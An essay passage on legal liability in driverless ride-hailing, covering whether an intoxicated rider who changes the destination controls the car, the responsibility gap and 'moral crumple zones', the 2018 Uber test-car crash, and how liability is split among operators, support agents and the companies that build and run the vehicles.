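Who is responsible could change if the car asks the rider for help with the driving. According to a 2023 paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, encouraging an intoxicated passenger to help in this way could be against the law. An operator should therefore avoid asking riders whether it is safe to pass a parked van, though asking which pharmacy they want to go to doesn't raise this problem.

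No appellate court appears to have decided whether a rider in a driverless taxi drives or controls the car by changing its destination. The better view is that she does not, as long as she stays out of the driver's seat. Sitting there could make her the operator under California's definition, and elsewhere it would strengthen the argument that she had physical control of the car. Waymo's rule against sitting there therefore protects a drunk rider from this legal risk as well as from the temptation to touch the wheel. If she asks a support agent to enter the address, the argument that she controls the car is weaker still, because the agent sends the command.

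If it were a crime for a drunk rider to enter a new address, some people would drive themselves instead, which is also a practical reason to protect the rider.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

The rider chose a pharmacy, the agent placed a pin and the ADS picked a parking space, so blame for any harm can be shifted among them. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can act in ways nobody controls well enough to be fairly blamed for. Splitting one decision among several people and a computer seems to make this problem worse.

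In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish raised the opposite concern, that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 partly supports her argument. As *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recounts, investigators found that the safety driver was distracted by her phone until half a second before impact. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but the company arguably was too, because it relied on one bored person to catch its software's mistakes.

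The usual reply to both worries is that the operator is responsible for everything, because it hired the agent or the agent's employer, put the ADS on the road and took the fare. This reply is strong when the injury is serious. The rider with the broken leg doesn't have to prove whether the pin or the parking space contributed more to her injury if the same company is liable for both. A British insurer may also have to pay her before anyone works that out.

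It is less convincing when several companies provide the ride. One may run the app, another employ the agent, a third own the car and a fourth have built the automated driving system. A court can still divide the damages among them, but the rider has to identify the right companies and get records from each. A rule that makes one company answerable for the whole journey, like the licensed operator in Britain's 2024 Act, would spare the rider most of that work.

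The reply also does little for riders with small losses. A rider whom an agent sends to the wrong branch may arrive after closing time and pay $25 for another trip. If this happened to 10,000 riders in a year, they would lose $250,000 in total, but a class-action waiver would require each rider to pursue her own $25, and few would bother. The operator is legally responsible for the mistake but will probably never pay for it unless a regulator takes an interest or the company gives refunds.

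Criminal law leaves the largest gap in responsibility. Misplacing a pin is an ordinary mistake, and ordinary negligence is rarely a crime. The support manager might know that agents keep choosing the wrong side of that building, while the mapping team knows that the road there is dangerous, so neither sees the whole risk. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what a company's employees knew, but later courts have been wary of using that method to prove criminal intent. The company might therefore pay for the broken leg even though neither it nor any employee committed a crime.

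That may be the right result for a single misplaced pin, but it is harder to defend after the tenth injury at the same curb, when the operator's call records would include months of rider complaints about it.
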